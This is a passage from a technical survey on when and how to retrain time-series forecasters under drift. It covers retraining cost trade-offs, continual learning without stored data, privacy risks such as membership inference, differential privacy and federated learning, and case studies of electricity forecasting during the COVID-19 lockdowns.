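| 1 | $400 | $0 | $400 |
| 2 | $200 | $25 | $225 |
| 4 | $100 | $75 | $175 |
| 8 | $50 | $175 | $225 |
| 52 | $8 | $1,275 | $1,283 |

The best interval is $\sqrt{2c/a}$ weeks, where $a$ is the weekly growth in the cost of error, here $50. If demand were more stable and $a$ were $0.50, the best interval would be 40 weeks, consistent with the retail result. Because of the square root, an error in estimating $a$ causes a proportionally smaller error in the interval. An operator who overestimates $a$ fourfold retrains every two weeks instead of every four and pays $225 a week instead of $175.

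Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the best schedule, $T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$, where $L$ is the most the loss can change when the model is one period fresher. They suggest using it to check whether retraining is worth considering at all. In the example, $L$ is 1 MW and the limit over 52 weeks is 49 retrainings, but the best schedule needs only 12. The limit rules out retraining entirely only if each retraining costs more than about $130,000, but retraining stops being worthwhile above $33,800, which is what a single retraining halfway through the year saves.

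In practice the growth in error is unknown. Regol and colleagues' method estimates it as follows:

1. Take the few models and data sets from the past and record each model's loss on every later data set.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts the loss of any model in any later period, including models that do not exist yet.
3. Work out the likely range of total cost if the operator retrains now and if the operator waits, and choose the option with the lower 95th percentile.

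A cost-aware retraining method had the lowest combined cost on six of the seven classification data sets it was tested on. On the electricity-price stream, the best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times on average when $\alpha$ was 0.1 and never when it was 0.9, while the method retrained 2.5 times and 0.1 times, respectively. ADWIN, which ignores cost, retrained once in both cases. Even with the hindsight schedule, the model was right only 83% of the time, slightly less often than a forecast that repeats the last label.

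A policy can also have a low total cost but very poor accuracy. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) used 13 streams to compare a cost rule with a policy that ignores cost. When retraining was cheap, the cost rule was clearly better on 10 streams. When retraining cost ten times as much, the other policy was ahead on five. On two of the remaining streams, the cost rule almost stopped retraining and had a much lower total cost, but its accuracy fell to 43% and 25%.

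### Schedules against triggers

A fixed retraining schedule is hard to outperform. Dasari gave each policy a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings on streams of 10,000 cases with a change at the midpoint. The model stayed fixed between retrainings, and labels arrived immediately.

| Policy | Accuracy after a sudden change | After a gradual change | With recurring changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70% | 71% | 56% |
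| Retrain when errors pass a threshold | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| Retrain on an ADWIN alarm | 61% | 55% | 58% |
| Never retrain | 49% | 50% | 53% |

The error threshold often used its retraining budget responding to noise before the change. ADWIN retrained too little, using only 30% of its budget under gradual drift. The triggers' lead under recurring drift was not statistically significant. Schedules can skip retrainings, because a new one can't start while another is under way. If training and deployment take 520 steps and retraining is scheduled every 500, every second retraining is skipped. When Dasari also updated the classifier on every case as it arrived, the choice of policy made no practical difference.

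Kwak and colleagues train a small network to predict rising forecast error from recent errors, and retrain the forecaster when the network's prediction is unusually high. Their method had the best average rank with all three forecasters, though its lead over a fixed schedule was not significant for TimesNet. Regol and colleagues' method, adapted to forecasting, ranked below the fixed schedule with all three.

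To check that timing mattered, Kwak and colleagues spread the same number of retrainings evenly over the test period. With DLinear on ETTh1, about 17 evenly spaced retrainings gave an MSE of 0.562, well above the 0.457 of a fixed model. But in their main comparison, 16 retrainings at a regular interval gave 0.451. Two almost identical schedules should not produce errors that differ by about a quarter, so something besides timing probably differed between the runs.

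### Forecasts that change the outcome

All of these comparisons assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome. But a shop uses its sales forecast to decide how much to stock, which limits how much it can sell. Researchers call such predictions performative. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) proves that retraining can converge to a poor model in such cases.

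In the simplest case, a forecast $\theta$ leads to outcomes with mean $\mu_0 + \mu\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0 + \sigma\theta$. Retraining sets the next forecast to the mean of the latest outcomes. Suppose a shop's weekly sales have mean $20 + 0.8\theta$. A forecast of 50 leads to average sales of 60, so retraining raises the forecast to 60. Average sales then rise to 68, and to about 74 after the next retraining. A detector would report rising demand, although the forecasts cause the rise.

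Retraining settles at a forecast of 100, which matches average sales and has a mean squared error of $30^2 = 900$. A forecast of 25 would halve that error. Average sales would then be 40, so the forecast would be 15 too low, but the standard deviation would fall from 30 to 15, giving an error of $15^2 + 15^2 = 450$. In general, the error where retraining settles exceeds the lowest possible error by a fraction $\sigma^2/(1-\mu)^2$, which is 100% here.

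Kabra and Patel propose penalizing large values of $\theta$ at each retraining. With the right penalty strength, 0.6 in this example, the forecast settles at 25. Finding that strength requires knowing how outcomes respond to forecasts, which operators rarely do. Minimizing forecast error is also a poor goal when the forecast affects the outcome, and the shop might not want this remedy because it would sell 40 units a week instead of 100.

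If forecasts affect only the mean ($\sigma = 0$), retraining with unlimited data in each round settles on the most accurate forecast. With a fixed number of outcomes per round, the sampling error in one model affects the data for the next. At $\mu = 0.8$, the variance of the forecast ends up 2.8 times that of a single fit. Kabra and Patel prove that a growing penalty on changes from the previous model removes this error.

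Repeated retraining may also fail to converge. Suppose drivers avoid a road when its traffic forecast is high, so that a forecast of $\theta$ produces average traffic of $220 - 1.2\theta$. A forecast of 100 would be exactly right, but a forecast of 90 produces traffic of 112. Retraining then changes the forecast to 112, which produces traffic of 86, and a forecast of 86 produces 117, so the error grows with each retraining.

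Tests on recorded data can't detect any of this. The Walmart sales in Zanotti's data reflect the stock Walmart actually ordered, and they stay the same whichever model a researcher runs on them.

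## Experiments in which the old data is withheld

Scheduled retraining requires stored records. An operator who must delete readings after a month lacks them, as does one who received a trained forecaster without its data. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for the missing examples, but some keep part of the information that the deletion was meant to remove.

### Limits on keeping data

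In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the main limits on keeping personal data. Article 5 lets an organisation keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to erasure in certain cases, for example when they withdraw the consent that the processing relied on. Exceptions include longer storage for research and statistics, with safeguards. A household's hourly meter readings are personal data because they relate to identifiable people. A shop's weekly sales of one product usually are not, though a contract may still restrict them.

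Deleting the readings may not be enough, because the model trained on them still exists. In Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone, using any means they might reasonably use, could extract personal data about people in the training data from the model itself or obtain it through queries. Authorities judge this case by case and can consider how well the model resists known attacks. If a model fails the test, the GDPR continues to apply to it after the raw data is deleted.

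### Forgetting a season

Suppose a region heats and cools with electricity. In winter, demand falls by 50 MW for each extra degree, and in summer it rises by 100 MW. A forecasting model has a single temperature coefficient, which moves 1% of the way towards the value that currently fits after each hourly outcome. After the 2,160 updates of a 90-day summer, $0.99^{2160}$ of the winter value remains, which is less than a billionth. When winter returns, the coefficient is wrong by 150 MW per degree. Halving that error takes 69 hours, and removing 95% of it takes about 12 days.

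The squared error shrinks by a factor of $0.99^2$ each hour, so the total over the relearning period equals $1/(1 - 0.99^2) \approx 50$ hours at the initial error. Fifty hours is about 2% of a 90-day season but 15% of a two-week holiday period. A 24-hour feedback delay adds another 24 hours at the initial error. Forgetting therefore adds the most error when conditions are short-lived and return often.

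A linear model with separate coefficients for heating and cooling would avoid the problem, because summer data would not change the heating coefficient. In a neural network, most parameters affect the forecasts for both seasons, so summer updates also change the winter forecasts.

### Penalties on changing important parameters

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to protect the parameters that mattered most for the old data. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

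$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of parameter $i$ after training on the old data, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. The importance $F_i$ measures how strongly the old forecasts depended on that parameter. For squared error, it is the average squared derivative of the forecast with respect to the parameter, divided by the noise variance. The operator has to calculate $F_i$ before deleting the data, so someone who receives only the finished model cannot use the method.

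Suppose a coefficient was 2 after fitting the old data, with an importance of 4, and the new data alone would give 3, with an importance of 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalised fit is $(4 \times 2 + 1 \times 3)/5 = 2.2$. If the mapping has not changed and the difference is noise, 2.2 is what a fit to all the data would give. If concept drift has moved the true coefficient to 3, the penalty keeps the forecaster close to a relation that no longer holds.

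For a linear forecaster, the old loss is exactly quadratic, and a penalty with the full matrix $S$ gives recursive least squares. Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal entries, so it ignores the correlation between inputs. Suppose two neighbouring hours in a lookback window both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Raising both coefficients by $d$ adds $3.8d^2$ to the old loss, while raising one and lowering the other by $d$ adds only $0.2d^2$. The diagonal penalty is $2d^2$ in both cases, which is about half the true increase in the first case and ten times the true increase in the second. Neighbouring inputs in lookback windows are often correlated, so this weakness probably matters more in forecasting than in many other uses.

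### Matching the old model, and generated examples

Distillation stores a copy of the old model instead of any data. While the model trains on new examples, the loss also penalises forecasts that differ from the copy's forecasts. With squared error and a weight $\beta$ on the copy, this amounts to training on a blended target:

$$(1 - \beta)\,y + \beta f_{\text{old}}(x)$$

If solar panels have cut noon demand from 800 to 600 MW and $\beta$ is 0.5, the model learns to predict 700 MW. The method also preserves old behaviour only for inputs that still arrive. In summer it compares the two models on hot days, so it does little to preserve the forecasts for cold days.

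Generative replay can replace the missing old data with generated examples. The operator trains a second model to produce realistic old inputs and uses the old forecaster to predict their outcomes. Summer updates can then include generated winter days. Errors build up if each new generator learns partly from the last one's output. If the generator were retrained monthly and lost 2% of the variance in the data each time, only 62% would remain after two years. The generated outcomes also follow the old mapping from inputs to outcomes.

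For a linear forecaster, a generator does not improve accuracy, because the fit depends only on the sums $S$ and $b$, which the operator can store exactly. For a neural network, a generator can reproduce some of its training records almost unchanged, in which case the operator has not really deleted them.

### Tests with and without old examples

Forecasting experiments often combine several remedies, which makes it hard to judge each one separately. *HQNN-CL* (2026) combined elastic weight consolidation with replay, so its stock-price forecaster still had stored examples. After three successive training periods on each of four stocks, the loss of accuracy on earlier periods was zero to four decimal places. This is surprising, since almost any change to shared parameters should slightly change the errors on earlier periods. Because the experiment also used replay, it provides little evidence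 of how well elastic weight consolidation works alone.

Results also depend on the order in which conditions arrive. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026), on predicting road users' movements, points out that many evaluations repeat one or a few fixed orders and vary only the random starting values. A recorded demand stream has just one order, so a method's success on it is a single observation, even if researchers rerun the training many times.

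*Attention-based Experience Replay Framework for Continual Learning* (2026) compared replay with full retraining on transformer data and groundwater levels. Full retraining had the best results on several data sets, and replay came close with less computation. Without drift, choosing the stored examples at random worked well and took very little computation. Replay still requires the operator to keep raw data, so it does not satisfy an erasure request.

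*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) includes a test in which an AI agent forecasts demand for a fictional furniture retailer with three shops. Each simulated year, the agent receives only one shop's sales for the past year, because the data warehouse has discarded older exports. It must then forecast five years of demand, including for shops and products missing from that data. The underlying growth rates and price effects stay constant, but the data appears to drift because the shop and the column names change. Agents keep their workspace from year to year and can save code and trained models. They could presumably also save the old sales files, which would defeat the purpose of withholding them.

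### A pool of saved forecasters

Another approach to recurring conditions is to stop training a model when its conditions end and bring it back when they return. Svoboda, Basterrech and Kozal (2023) applied a related idea to natural gas consumption, using change-point detection to select among a collection of models. Zhan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Evolution Pool*, developed a version that stores no past observations. It works as follows:

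1. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the newest lookback window.
2. Compare them with the stored mean and spread of each forecaster in the pool, and pick the nearest.
3. If the window's mean is more than three standard deviations from that forecaster's mean, copy the forecaster and add the copy to the pool. Otherwise use the forecaster as it is.
4. Issue the forecast. When the outcome arrives, train only the forecaster that made it, and skip the training if the outcome seems to belong to a different regime.
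5. Delete any forecaster that has been idle for more than 1.5 times as long as it was in use.

Suppose a household's average load varies around 2.0 kW in winter with a standard deviation of 0.2 kW. A spring window with a mean of 1.2 kW is four standard deviations lower, so a copy of the winter forecaster takes over and learns from the new data. The winter version stays unchanged until high loads return.

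The pool chooses a forecaster using only the level and spread of the inputs. By the proof on label-free monitors, it cannot respond when the mapping from inputs to targets changes but the inputs do not. A new tariff that moved demand from evening to midday would leave the daily average unchanged, so the pool would keep using the same forecaster. That forecaster would learn the new pattern through its updates but overwrite the old one.

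Zhan and colleagues tested the pool with seven base models on one series from each of eight data sets. The models forecast only once every $H$ steps, so training could not use future outcomes. Adding the pool to a single model that updated on every pair reduced the MSE in 47 of 56 cases, by 3.5% on average. The table gives the median change over the seven models, calculated from their results.

| Series | Length | Median change in MSE | Largest reduction |
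|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity client | 3 years | −5.3% | −10.2% |
| ETTh1 | 20 months | −1.8% | −8.7% |
| ETTh2 | 20 months | −4.4% | −11.4% |
| ETTm1 | 5 months | −5.0% | −18.4% |
| ETTm2 | 5 months | −1.1% | −3.4% |
| Exchange rate | 1990–2016 | −5.6% | −23.9% |
| Traffic | 2 years | 0% | 0% |
| Weather (dew point) | 4 years | −0.2% | −0.4% |

The weather series is the longest of the hourly ones and should have a strong yearly cycle, yet the pool hardly helped. One possible reason is the deletion rule, which removes a forecaster used for three summer months after at most four and a half idle months, well before the next summer. Zhan and colleagues recommend a higher threshold for yearly cycles. Relearning may also do little harm when a season lasts for months, as in the temperature example. The five-month series are too short to contain a yearly cycle, so the gains on them must come from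 shorter-lived changes.

The average reduction in error also depended on the base model. It was 8% for the TCN and less than 1% for SegRNN, which already had the lowest error on five of the eight series. In the online benchmarks, too, weak models gained most from updating.

The pool also did much better than methods that replay stored examples. On the exchange-rate series, its MSE with the TCN was 0.41, compared with 0.54 for the TCN with plain updates and 2.91 for replay. Replay had a higher error than plain updates on seven of the eight series. Old examples can do harm when they still follow an old mapping, but the gap is large enough to suggest another cause. Even at a one-step horizon, where there is no long delay, replay had an error of 0.189 on the exchange rate, compared with 0.033 for the TCN. The two implementations probably differed in more than the replay. The baselines also did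 not include a rule that repeats the last value, which is hard to beat on exchange rates.

It is uncertain whether the usual data sets contain much concept drift. *Black-Mamba* (2026) found material concept drift only in the exchange-rate and traffic data, and frozen and updated forecasters were almost equally accurate on most recorded data. On simulated streams whose rule did change, updating helped a lot. Zhan and colleagues' method detected no change in its traffic series, and Zhao and Shen found no significant concept drift in their traffic series. The three studies measure change in different ways, and a detector that follows the mean could easily miss a change that another detector finds.

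*Continual Learning for very Short-Term Load Forecasting*, from the German high-performance computing centre HKHLR, describes a project that introduced drifts by hand into the load data of an industrial parts-cleaning machine before comparing methods. The change points are therefore known, but the results depend on how closely the artificial drifts resemble real reconfigurations.

### Pretrained forecasters

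An operator can also avoid needing old data by using a pretrained forecaster. The model has learned general patterns, such as daily cycles and trends, from many other series, and it adapts to a new series only through its inputs, without further training.

The lookback window is then the forecaster's only source of information about that series. An hourly window of 520 values covers about 22 days, so in December it contains nothing from the previous winter. A full year would take 8,760 values, and the operator would have to keep all of those raw readings. Longer windows may not improve accuracy. *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (2026) gave pretrained forecasters increasingly long inputs on ten tasks with more than 50,000 time steps. On aggregate, no model became more accurate when its input was longer than any it had seen in training.

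Pretrained forecasters can also miss information from outside the series. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 forecasting tasks, 46 of which have additional inputs such as prices or promotions. Most pretrained models could not use these inputs and often lost accuracy as a result. In a heat wave, a model that receives past demand but no temperature forecast would predict higher values only after demand had risen.

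Zhan and colleagues compared small models that learned online with the pool against three recent pretrained forecasters that received no further training. The iTransformer version had a lower error than TimesFM 2.5 on five of the eight series and a higher error on three. Its MSE on the electricity series was 0.256, compared with 0.355 for TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos 2. On ETTh2, its MSE was 2.54 and that of TimesFM 2.5 was 2.24. The iTransformer version took up about 1 MB and TimesFM 2.5 took up 882 MB. All the benchmarks used a window of 60 steps, which is two and a half days of hourly data. If that limit also applied to the pretrained models, their input was too short to contain a weekly cycle, and the comparison understates what they can do.

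*A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* describes post-training methods that retrieve similar past examples and add them to a pretrained forecaster's input. The parameters stay fixed, but an operator who retrieves examples from its own history has to keep that history, which is also the drawback of replay.

### A linear forecaster beside the pretrained one

ELF, by Lee and colleagues (called AdapTS in an early version of their paper), averages a pretrained model's forecast with that of a small linear forecaster. This gives the forecasts a longer memory without storing old readings. Before fitting the linear forecaster, ELF converts each window and outcome into frequencies and drops the highest ones. This makes the matrices used in the fit smaller, and dropping 10% to 20% of the frequencies hardly affects accuracy.

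The linear part updates the inverse of a matrix of sums, as recursive least squares does, so earlier windows can be discarded. The published equations have no forgetting factor, so after a long run new data will barely change the coefficients, and the linear forecaster will respond slowly to concept drift.

Most of the adaptation has to come from the weights in the average. One weight depends on all past losses of the two forecasters, and another only on recent ones. A third weight combines these two according to how well each has worked. A forecaster that suddenly gets worse therefore loses influence within a few updates. If the mapping changes so that both forecasters are wrong, weights between 0 and 1 cannot be relied on to correct them.

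Lee and colleagues tested five pretrained models on nine data sets, with horizons of 30, 96 and 336 steps and an update every 200 steps. ELF reduced the error in every case. This comparison is the relevant one for an operator because the models received fresh inputs at every step. The table shows the mean absolute scaled error at 96 steps. This measure is the forecast's absolute error divided by the error of a seasonal repetition rule within the lookback window.

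| Pretrained model | ETTm1, alone | ETTm1, with ELF | Traffic, alone | Traffic, with ELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTM | 0.973 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.843 |
| TimesFM | 1.016 | 0.919 | Not tested | Not tested |
| VisionTS | 1.050 | 0.920 | 0.943 | 0.831 |
| Chronos | 1.164 | 0.921 | 0.746 | 0.713 |
| Moirai | 1.239 | 0.929 | 0.752 | 0.735 |

On ETTm1, the five models differ by up to 27% on their own and by about 1% with ELF. The linear forecaster probably accounts for most of the accuracy there, and an operator might do nearly as well with it alone. On Traffic, the models still differ widely with ELF, and the two best ones gain only 2% to 4% from it, so the pretrained part clearly contributes. Gains are also small on ETTh2, at most about 5% for any model or horizon.

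ELF added 0.38 seconds per update on two processors. Lee and colleagues found it about 2,500 times faster than continually fine-tuning TTM, a small pretrained model, and 5.9% more accurate on average on the transformer data. Some of the benefit may come from fitting the series being forecast, which the pretrained models never trained on, rather than from adapting to drift. A test against a linear forecaster fitted once and then frozen would separate the two effects.

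### Test series in the training data

Lee and colleagues left out TimesFM's results on the Traffic and Electricity data because TimesFM had trained on both. Such overlaps are common. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 pretrained forecasters and found 401 data sets, only 6% of which had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of them. One data set of Australian electricity demand was used to train some models and as a supposedly unseen test for others.

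Overlaps between training and test data are hard to find because the same data can appear under different names or in different versions. The same Portuguese electricity records are called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third. Solar power data exists in versions with different regions and time steps, so one model may train on five-minute readings while another is tested on hourly totals. In documented cases, leakage between training and test sets improved scores by more than 50%.

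Removing every copy of the test data from the training data would still leave indirect leakage. Meyer and colleagues describe a model that trains on the German share index through the COVID-19 crash and is then tested on the American S&P 500 for the same months. The two indices fell together, so the model can reproduce the fall without any skill that would help in the next crisis. This matters especially for drift because shared shocks are among the largest changes in recorded data. A test on past data may therefore make a pretrained forecaster look better at handling sudden change than it will be in use.

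The fev-bench benchmark relies on developers to report which test series their model trained on. Its rules do not count a copy of a series with a different time step as overlap, so they would allow the solar example. Shchur and colleagues consider self-reporting the only practical option, because detecting overlap automatically would require inferring a model's training data from the model itself, which they regard as an unsolved problem for large training collections.

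Leakage of this kind favours pretrained models, so it can't explain why the small online models beat TimesFM 2.5 on Traffic and Electricity in Zhan and colleagues' tests. It does weaken the evidence when a pretrained model wins on an old public data set. The safest test uses values recorded after the model's release.

### Finding out who was in the training data

A membership-inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was part of a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models* (2024) gives the example of a patient's heart recording. If the model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who already has the recording and finds that it was in the training data learns the patient's diagnosis.

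The attack works because models usually have smaller errors on data they were trained on. Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) tested several versions in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*. In a standard one, the attacker trains many imitation models, some with the record in question and some without it. Suppose the forecast error on the record averages 0.8 for the models trained with it and 1.0 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. An error of 0.82 from the real model would then be about five times as likely if that model had been trained on the record.

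A person usually contributes many records, and the evidence from them accumulates. Ten independent records that each favour membership by 1.5 to 1 together favour it by 58 to 1. Johansson and colleagues multiply the scores in the same way, although their records overlap and are not independent. Each person in their data contributed 14,881 windows.

Johansson and colleagues attacked two types of neural forecaster, an LSTM and N-HiTS, trained on electrical recordings from the brain or on electricity load. Each model was trained on data from 20 patients or clients, and the attacker had 64 imitation models. For N-HiTS and the brain recordings, most versions of the attack identified every training patient with no false alarms in all five runs. In that experiment, the imitation models could train on the targets' own data. Attacks on the electricity data were less successful, which Johansson and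 colleagues attribute partly to clients having similar daily routines.

These results overstate the danger to a large utility in some ways. Attacks worked better when fewer people were in the training data, and a utility may train on a million households instead of 20. Each run also had only 20 people outside the training data, so the true false-alarm rate could be about 3% even though five runs produced no false alarms. Johansson and colleagues describe the electricity clients as households, but they excluded any whose average hourly total was below 200 kW. Ordinary homes use far less than that, even after allowing for how the totals were added up, so the clients were probably businesses or whole buildings.

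Johansson and colleagues stopped training when the error on separate clients stopped improving, and concluded that this prevented overfitting. For N-HiTS on electricity, however, the MSE was 73% higher on the test clients than on the training clients. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the clients, but the attack exploits gaps of this kind. Longer forecast horizons also made the models more vulnerable.

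Under the 2024 opinion, a successful membership attack is evidence that a model is not anonymous, but it is not conclusive because it does not extract the readings themselves. An operator who deletes a household's data but keeps the model cannot assume that the model retains nothing about that household.

### What stored summaries reveal

Sums and averages can also expose individuals. Two successive copies of the sums behind recursive least squares reveal the newest input, as the earlier calculation showed. Even a single copy can reveal a lot if it describes one household. For an hourly forecaster, the diagonal of $S$ holds the discounted total of squared demand at each position in the window, and the other entries show how demand at different hours is related. If the operator updates the sums only once a day at midnight, each position corresponds to a fixed hour, and the diagonal gives the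 household's typical daily profile.

The pool of saved forecasters stores a mean and a spread for each regime. For a household, a regime with almost no demand probably means that nobody was home. The number of such regimes and how long each was in use would reveal something about the family's travel. Each forecaster also trains on only part of a single series, and smaller training populations have been found easier to attack, which suggests that these forecasters are vulnerable.

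Adding together the sums from many households before storing them reduces the risk. Subtracting successive totals for 1,000 households gives their combined contribution, which is much harder to separate by household. However, one set of coefficients then has to serve every household.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three co-authors introduced in 2006, limits how much any output can depend on one person. A randomised calculation satisfies it with parameter $\varepsilon$ if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. This limits attacks that try to identify whose data was used, because the share of members an attacker finds is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-members wrongly identified as members. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false-alarm rate of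 0.1%, the attacker finds at most 0.27% of the members. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee at that false-alarm rate.

The usual way to publish a total is to cap each person's contribution at $\Delta$ and add random noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\Delta/\varepsilon$. Suppose a utility caps hourly demand at 5 kW per household and sets $\varepsilon = 1$. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 7 kW, which is 0.7% of the total for 1,000 households averaging 1 kW each, but 35% for 20 such households.

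Repeated releases need more noise. If $\varepsilon = 1$ must cover a day's 24 hourly totals, the simplest method gives each hour $\varepsilon = 1/24$, and the noise for 1,000 households rises to 17% of the total. More careful accounting reduces the noise needed, but on an endless stream the total loss of privacy keeps growing unless the noise grows too.

Privacy noise increases forecast error more when the data drift. With a constant mean, a forecaster can average over a longer record until the noise has almost no effect. But when the mean rises steadily, older observations become out of date, which limits how long the best window can be. In the earlier example with $D = 0.01$ and a noise variance of 1, the best window was 27 steps and the squared error was 0.055. If privacy noise raises the variance to 10, the best window becomes 58 steps and the error rises to 0.26, almost five times as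 much.

The strength of the privacy guarantee also depends on whether it covers a single window, a single reading or a whole household. With a lookback window of 100 hours and a horizon of 20, as in the attack experiments, a single reading appears in up to 120 training windows, so a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ for each window becomes $\varepsilon = 1.2$ for the reading. For a client's 14,881 windows, simple addition gives about 149, which is too weak to give meaningful protection. To protect households, an operator should cap each household's total contribution and add noise to it, which usually reduces accuracy more than protecting single windows.

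### Training without pooling data

Federated learning keeps raw data at the sites that collected it. In the standard method, federated averaging, a server sends the current model to each site. Each site trains the model on its own data and returns the updated parameters, which the server averages for the next round.

Linear forecasters can do this without losing accuracy. Each site sends its own $S$ and $b$, and the server adds them. The totals, and therefore the coefficients, are the same as if all the data had been in one place. Neural networks have no such sums, and averaging their parameters only approximates a model trained on pooled data. The approximation gets worse as the sites' data differ more.

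Concept drift often reaches sites at different times. If one of ten sites gets many solar panels and its coefficient should fall by 60, averaging with equal weights lowers the shared coefficient by about 6 in that round. The forecast stays wrong at the changed site and becomes slightly wrong at the other nine. Letting each site keep its own final layer would help, but each of those layers would learn from less data.

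*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026) uses two stores of replay examples to limit forgetting in this setting. A shared forecaster first trains for 100 rounds on a base period, then adapts for five rounds at a time as new hourly data arrives, at ten times the learning rate. It uses 12 hours of input to forecast 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead.

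This design keeps raw data from leaving a site, but the site still has to store some of it. It suits a group of hospitals or utilities that are not allowed to share records. If a customer asks for erasure, the site must still remove that customer's examples from both stores, and the shared model may retain what it learned from them. The parameters that sites send can also reveal local data, particularly when a site trains on only a few new records. Cryptographic methods can let the server see only the sum of the sites' contributions, but they do not prevent membership attacks on the finished model.

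## Deployed forecasters and the COVID-19 shock

The lockdowns of spring 2020 began on exact dates, whereas most of the recorded streams in the earlier tests have no known change points. The lockdowns disrupted forecasting models that utilities, hospitals and banks were relying on. They are the closest thing on record to an experiment on sudden concept drift, but they were a single event.

### French electricity demand in lockdown

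The French utility EDF forecasts electricity demand mainly with generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up separate fitted curves, such as one for temperature and one for the time of year. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, fitted a GAM for each half-hour of the day to national data from 2012 to August 2019. The inputs included demand one day and one week earlier, so even the fixed model received recent demand data.

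The fixed model's average error rose from 1.39% of demand in the months before lockdown to 4.83% in the first month of lockdown. The increase was noticeable without a change detector, and experts corrected the forecasts by hand.

Obst and colleagues then tested several ways of updating the model. The most accurate single method kept the fitted curves fixed and used a Kalman filter to re-estimate ten coefficients that scale and combine them. Each half-hour model stores only those ten estimates and a 10 × 10 matrix of their uncertainties, so it needs no old readings. In the version with a "break", the researchers supplied the lockdown date and sharply raised the filter's uncertainty on that day, so the next few outcomes changed the coefficients substantially.

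| Method | 1 Sep – 15 Mar | 16 Mar – 15 Apr | 16 Apr – 7 Jun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed GAM | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Least squares with a forgetting factor | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with a break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Gradient steps on lockdown data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| GAM that treats every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
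| Weighted average of all the forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

In the first month, the filter with a break removed 61% of the rise in error, and the filter without one removed 34%. From mid-April, they removed 87% and 71%. Much of the early benefit therefore came from a person supplying the date of the break, which is easy for a lockdown but impossible for most drift.

The Saturday model was less accurate than the fixed GAM, but including it reduced the weighted average's error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%. The Saturday model forecast too little demand while the other models forecast too much, so their errors partly cancelled.

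The recovery percentages are rough because they assume that the error would have stayed at 1.39% without the pandemic. The months before lockdown were autumn and winter, and spring demand may be easier to forecast. Obst and colleagues also used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts, which lowers every error in the table. The study was retrospective and its comparison left out the forecasts that experts had corrected by hand, so it can't show how much the filter would have added to what EDF was already doing.

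### Separating the inputs from the mapping

The lockdown caused concept drift in models that forecast demand from the weather and the calendar, because demand at a given temperature on a given weekday fell sharply. The lockdown did not affect those inputs, so a monitor that tracked only them would have had no change to detect.

Past demand was also an input, and its distribution changed because recent values were unusually low. That alone would have been covariate shift, and a correct mapping from yesterday's demand to today's would have handled much of it. But the mapping also changed. When Obst and colleagues refitted the evening model to lockdown data, only the coefficients on past demand changed noticeably. The Monday coefficient, which multiplies Sunday's demand, fell the most, and the Saturday coefficient rose.

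Suppose demand is normally 50 GW on Sundays and 60 GW on Mondays, so the model learns to add 20% to Sunday's demand. If lockdown demand is 45 GW on Sunday and 47 GW on Monday, the model forecasts 54 GW for Monday. Using Sunday's lockdown demand lowers the forecast by 6 GW, but it is still 7 GW too high because the usual jump at the start of the working week no longer happens.

Closed workplaces were a missing variable, like rooftop solar in the earlier example. Recording them would not have made reweighting possible, because the French data from before March 2020 contained no lockdown days.

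Italy's lockdown began a week before the French one, so Obst and colleagues refitted an Italian model to the first data from the Italian lockdown, scaled the change in its coefficients to French demand, and added it to the French model. On 16 and 17 March, the root mean squared error was 1,984 MW with the Italian adjustment, 3,005 MW for the fixed GAM and 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter with a break. But Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the adjusted model's error was 6.09%, about twice that of the fixed GAM.

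### A forecasting competition ten months later

The engineering association IEEE hosted a competition on forecasting electricity demand after the first shock. Teams predicted the hourly demand of a city with an average load of about 1.1 GW, 16 to 40 hours ahead, for 30 days from mid-January 2021. The organisers released the data one day at a time, so teams could update their models but could not train on future values (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022, *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition*).

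The benchmark used demand from the latest complete day of the same type (weekday, Saturday or Sunday) as its forecast. Its mean absolute error was 15.5 MW on the official leaderboard in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*. Ten of the 20 teams that finished did worse than the benchmark, and the top three had errors of 10.8, 11.8 and 11.9 MW. Farrokhabadi and colleagues found that only nine teams beat the benchmark by a statistically significant margin.

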